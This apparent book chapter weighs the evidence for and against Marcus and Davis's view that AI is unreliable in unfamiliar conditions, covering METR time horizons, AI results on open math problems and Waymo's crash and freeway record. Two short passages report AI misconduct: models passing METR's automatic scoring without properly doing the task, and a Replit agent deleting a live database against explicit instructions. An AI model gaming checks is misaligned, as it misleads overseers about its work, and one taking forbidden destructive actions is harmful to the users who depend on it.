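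The errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the two largest groups as misjudged positions, directions or paths in an image (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Because their errors follow a pattern, the models resemble the patchy system, and a user could learn not to rely on them to count things in a photograph.

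Small error rates matter more in longer jobs. If an agent gets each step right 97 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will fail a 23-step job more than half the time.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how well a model handles longer tasks by its time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and tests the model on the same tasks. The model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The time horizon is how long a task takes people at the point where the curve crosses 50 percent success. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR (2026)), one of the measure's developers warns that readers overstate its precision and that it does not show how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people.

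The graph of rising time horizons became popular with forecasters in spring 2025. That April, Marcus and Davis's *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the care put into the tasks but called the measure arbitrary. According to the graph, GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people four minutes. Marcus and Davis replied that one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50 percent on both. The time a person needs to count words depends mainly on the length of the passage, which is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a machine. Marcus and Davis also objected that the graph covered only software and didn't show which questions a computer could answer reliably.

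Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested part of this objection with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Marcus and Davis were right that the scale is uneven, and their point about other kinds of work still stands, but human time is a better guide to difficulty on these tasks than they allowed.

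Fifty percent is also a low standard for anything people depend on, and METR publishes figures for 80 percent too. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's time horizon as two hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. If the same curve held up to 99 percent, the horizon would be about half a minute, though fitted curves are least reliable at their far ends.

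Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. The ratio between them has therefore stayed roughly constant, even as models complete longer tasks at the 80 percent standard. METR estimates that the 50 percent horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, and with the ratio found for GPT-5, the 80 percent horizon would reach any given length about ten months after the 50 percent horizon did.

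The evidence on 80 percent reliability has fallen behind the models that people now use. Metavert lists a 50 percent time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, after METR corrected an initial figure of 14.5 hours. As of October 2026, METR had given no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and its report on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, included no 80 percent figure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, which means the best models solve so many that the set can barely measure their abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues said in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

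### Open problems and proof checkers

Marcus and Davis's main claim is about unfamiliar conditions, and open problems in mathematics provided a hard test of it in 2026, because no training text contains their solutions. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

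This rules out the broad claim that deep learning fails whenever it meets something new. Marcus and Davis could still defend the narrower claim that it fails when the conditions are new. The models had read the definitions and the known techniques, and the rules of proof are as fixed as the rules of Go, so the conditions were familiar even though the problems were new. That distinction is reasonable and fits what Marcus said earlier about closed-ended domains. But it has to be drawn before the results come in, because the claim predicts nothing if every success is counted as familiar ground afterwards.

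The solved problems are weaker evidence of reliability, because a mathematician needs to find a proof only once. The relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k as large as the budget allows. The count of solved problems also leaves out every failed attempt.

A proof checker makes it possible to rely on a model that succeeds only occasionally. In a formal language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by stated rules, and a small program checks each one. If a model has a 1 percent chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one in 300 attempts, and the checker rejects the faulty ones. How much one can trust the accepted proof then depends on the checker, not the model. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended,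 and more attempts won't help if the model has no chance of success.

Checkers also catch human errors. Axiom Math's agents produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, and the work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026).

### Work that nothing can check

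Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can verify that a market analysis is sound or that a letter to an upset customer has the right tone. A person or another model can review the output, but even a fairly good reviewer is a poor substitute for a proof checker when most attempts are wrong. Suppose again that 1 percent of attempts are correct, and that the reviewer accepts every correct one but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. About five in six of the accepted answers will be wrong.

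Automatic scoring can also overstate how often AI systems succeed. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers checked runs its software had scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate because the models had satisfied the scoring without properly doing the task.

Trying again also works only if a failed attempt does no damage. A faulty proof wastes some computing time. But Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a second attempt would not have restored the data.

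In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton study, so this is not an independent opinion. But it fits with how developers train models, since tasks that a program can score allow unlimited practice with feedback. METR (2026), which evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, called the model a substantial step up "on verifiable tasks". It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

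AI agents have improved at open-ended work, even if the gap is growing. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months. This is strong evidence that AI can improve even where a machine can't check the answer.

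Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly three projects in five, and a client can't tell from the score whether it would succeed again on the others. The research institute Epoch AI set a different standard, closer to what an employer needs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

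## The road record of self-driving cars

Driving is as open-ended as most office work, but its failures are easier to count. Operators of driverless cars in the US must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same places. Marcus used driverless cars to illustrate the robustness gap before he and Davis had a name for it.

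### Leaves, parades and wet concrete

In a 2016 interview, which Marcus reprinted in his 2023 essay on self-driving cars, he said the cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. He noted that Google's great triumph of late 2015 had been getting its cars to recognize leaves. Many other things appear on roads too rarely to supply much data. A person who comes across a parade can reason that the street is full of people and that it would be best to wait. Marcus thought a car might be confused by the crowd if the people in it didn't match the car's stored examples of individual pedestrians.

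By August 2023 Marcus granted that snow and rain had become less of a problem. That month California let two companies, Waymo and Cruise, run their robotaxis around the clock across all of San Francisco. Five days later, news broke that a Cruise car had gotten stuck in wet concrete. Ten more cars stalled in a busy street because they had lost contact with their control center. The wet concrete incident fits Marcus's argument that the cars will always encounter something new, however much data they learn from. The stalled cars are instead evidence that the design depended on a connection to people elsewhere.

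Cruise's worst incident came that October, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned the company, later gave up on robotaxis.

### Interventions, deaths and the statistics of rare events

On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, Marcus said the best driverless cars needed human help about once every 10,000 miles, and that this was many orders of magnitude away from the human record on fatalities. Rutt looked up that record during the interview and found 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 80 million miles.

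These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. An intervention is any occasion when a person helps the car or takes over, and it may prevent only a delay. Human drivers also make mistakes far more often than they kill anyone. Marcus's car would need help 8,000 times in 80 million miles, the distance human drivers cover per death. If one in 8,000 of those interventions prevented a death, the car without help would be about as deadly as a human driver. If one in 100 did, it would be 80 times as deadly. Neither man had a figure for the share of interventions that prevented deaths. The intervention rate did show that the cars still needed people, which was also part of Marcus's point.

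He had better grounds for saying that a million accident-free miles would not be nearly enough to show that a car was as safe as a person. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to about 5 percent when rn reaches 3. After n miles without a death, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For a million miles, this upper bound is 300 deaths per 100 million miles, 240 times the human rate of 1.25. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000125, or 240 million, miles without a death.

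The human death rate varies from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to 224 million miles. It gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, which puts the requirement between 214 and 273 million miles. One death on a car's record would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles at Rutt's rate.

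### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That exceeds the calculation's 240 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths because the calculation assumes a record with none. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It also advises against using a national average because crash rates vary so much by place.

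Less severe crashes are more common, so they allow a comparison with human drivers sooner. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
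| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts every such crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. Its human baseline comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas. The baseline excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the baseline for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them are not reported to the police.

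Earlier results using the same approach have passed peer review. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, but only 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. Waymo reported that in a second study, over 56.7 million miles, they found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

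The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when the comparison was limited to people driving recent models, which have more safety features than the average driver's car, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

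In the Bloomberg feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know". Waymo carried out or collaborated on all the studies above. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow and that it can't adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver.

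Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends a good deal on the human baseline. Its rate of injury crashes is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), yet the reduction relative to human drivers is 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco, because the estimated human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. But the overall injury baseline would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to be no safer than people. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than the average driver does on the city streets where they operate, but it doesn't extend to freeways, snow or unmapped roads.

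Around the time their book came out, Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that self-driving cars were "perhaps a decade or so away". About seven years later, Waymo was providing around half a million paid trips a week in 15 US cities, according to a report quoted by the blog DSHR (2026). Their forecast was slightly too cautious if a driverless taxi within a city counts, but it can't be judged yet if they meant a car that can drive anywhere a person can.

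Marcus became more pessimistic after Cruise disclosed how much its cars relied on remote staff. In *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, he predicted that within a few years people would probably see the whole industry as an "epic fail". Waymo's growth has made that look wrong. He also predicted that private owners would not send their cars out to earn money as robotaxis this decade, and so far he has been right.

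### Dark signals and closed lanes

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights were out, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Fortune reported that the cars blocked streets and that Waymo temporarily suspended its service. Yoshida wrote in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that hundreds of cars stalled.

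Waymo said its cars were following confirmation procedures from early deployment, when its fleet was far smaller. It began refining these procedures for a larger fleet and updated the software to give every car "specific power outage context" so that it would proceed more decisively, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A dark traffic light is not especially unusual. The outage was so disruptive because it affected so many cars at once.

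Other problems followed as the service grew. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026) mentions trouble with flooded roads and with stopped school buses, which Waymo's cars had reportedly passed. An August headline in The Star read *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

Closed freeway lanes were the hardest problem to fix. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, and several had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026)). Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which is often fixed with a software update.

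The problem came back in the fall, when Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. There were three more on November 9, when three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Around the same time, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the incursions had continued despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere in the US, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

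At the end of November Waymo announced two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One was for the problem with closed lanes, which had caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled them by hand. A software update had fixed that problem before Waymo filed the notice. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) compares the freeway restriction to Waymo's response to its flood recall earlier in the year.

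This sequence supports Marcus more than any single odd incident does. Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes even though the company knew about them, had taken corrective action and had enormous amounts of driving data. The company's safety comparison covers only surface streets, so it is little help in judging how dangerous the freeway failures were.

### How a safer car can fail where people don't

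California called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard less than two months after the company announced that its cars had 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both claims can be true, because a crash rate depends mostly on common situations. People crash because they are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone. Software that avoids those mistakes can have a far better record than people even if it handles strange situations much worse.

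Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles whatever the conditions, while a driverless car has 0.5 in ordinary conditions and 80 in strange ones, 20 times the human rate. If one mile in a thousand is strange, the car's overall rate is 0.58, more than 85 percent below the human rate. If 5 percent of its miles were strange, its overall rate would be about 4.5, above the human rate.

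These numbers are invented, but they show why a good average need not carry over to a new city or type of road. They also bear on Waymo's argument that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed to handle many of the challenging situations people face. The argument is convincing for hazards that come up regularly at its scale, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. It is much less convincing for a police roadblock, which the cars could handle badly every time without changing the average much.

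Many of the reported failures don't show up in crash statistics. Engineers design self-driving cars to stop when unsure because this usually avoids hurting anyone, but the stopped cars can block streets. Waymo's figures include any collision with a stopped car, but not the delay to an ambulance behind it.

Self-driving cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. During a power cut, some human drivers will treat a dark traffic signal sensibly and others won't, but the cars in a fleet are likely to hesitate for the same reason all over the city. The advantage is that one update can correct them all, as with the police hand signals.

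### Mapped streets, extra sensors and remote staff

Those who expect data and engineering to close the robustness gap can point to Waymo, which has done what Marcus doubted. Its cars drive in traffic with nobody at the wheel, in far more places than Palo Alto, and hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo says its cars have driven the equivalent of more than 300 human lifetimes of driving. As of July 2026, it was preparing driverless service in four more cities, including Denver.

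Waymo doesn't credit this to scaling alone, though. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, said deploying such cars safely at scale takes more than better AI (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). Waymo has an interest in saying so, since it spent more than 15 years on the slow route and newer rivals hope for a faster one. Still, its cars use detailed maps, lidar and radar as well as cameras. The company restricts where they go and reviews each software release before using it. Marcus and Davis asked for such engineering habits in their chapter on trust, but Waymo's success doesn't show they were right that AI needs built-in common sense.

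Remote staff are the most disputed part of the system. Marcus argues that a car that frequently calls for help is only semi-autonomous, and that comparisons with human drivers mean little unless companies disclose how much the staff contribute. Waymo replies that its staff give the car extra information in uncommon situations, and that an outside audit found the program consistent with industry best practices. Tangermann (2026) reported in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that the issue reached Congress in February 2026.

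Waymo's crash record measures the cars and the staff who help them together, so it can't show how the cars would do alone. Who resolved a difficult moment makes little difference to a passenger or pedestrian as long as nobody was hurt, but it matters a great deal for judging the software. The number of requests for help per mile, and what would have happened without that help, would be better evidence.

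Tesla is testing a different approach that uses cameras without lidar. In the year after it launched its robotaxi service, it drove only 380,000 driverless miles, about as far as Waymo's fleet drives in a day. The report that DSHR quotes put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with safety monitors in the front seat. That is a bad sign, but 380,000 miles is too short a distance to show much about injuries, because human drivers would have only one or two injury crashes over that distance at the rate Waymo uses. In August 2025 Thirumalai told Fortune that the test for any rival system was whether it could match Waymo's safety record at the same scale.

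Marcus has mainly doubted how well Waymo's success will generalize. In a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on his newsletter, he wrote that the company operated in a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly very good weather. Waymo has since expanded well beyond a few cities, but its published safety comparison still includes little or no driving in snow. In June 2025 Metaculus opened a question on a bet between Marcus and Nathan Young about Waymo and Tesla's robotaxis. Its eight forecasters gave Marcus about a 66 percent chance of winning, and the question is due to resolve in March 2027.
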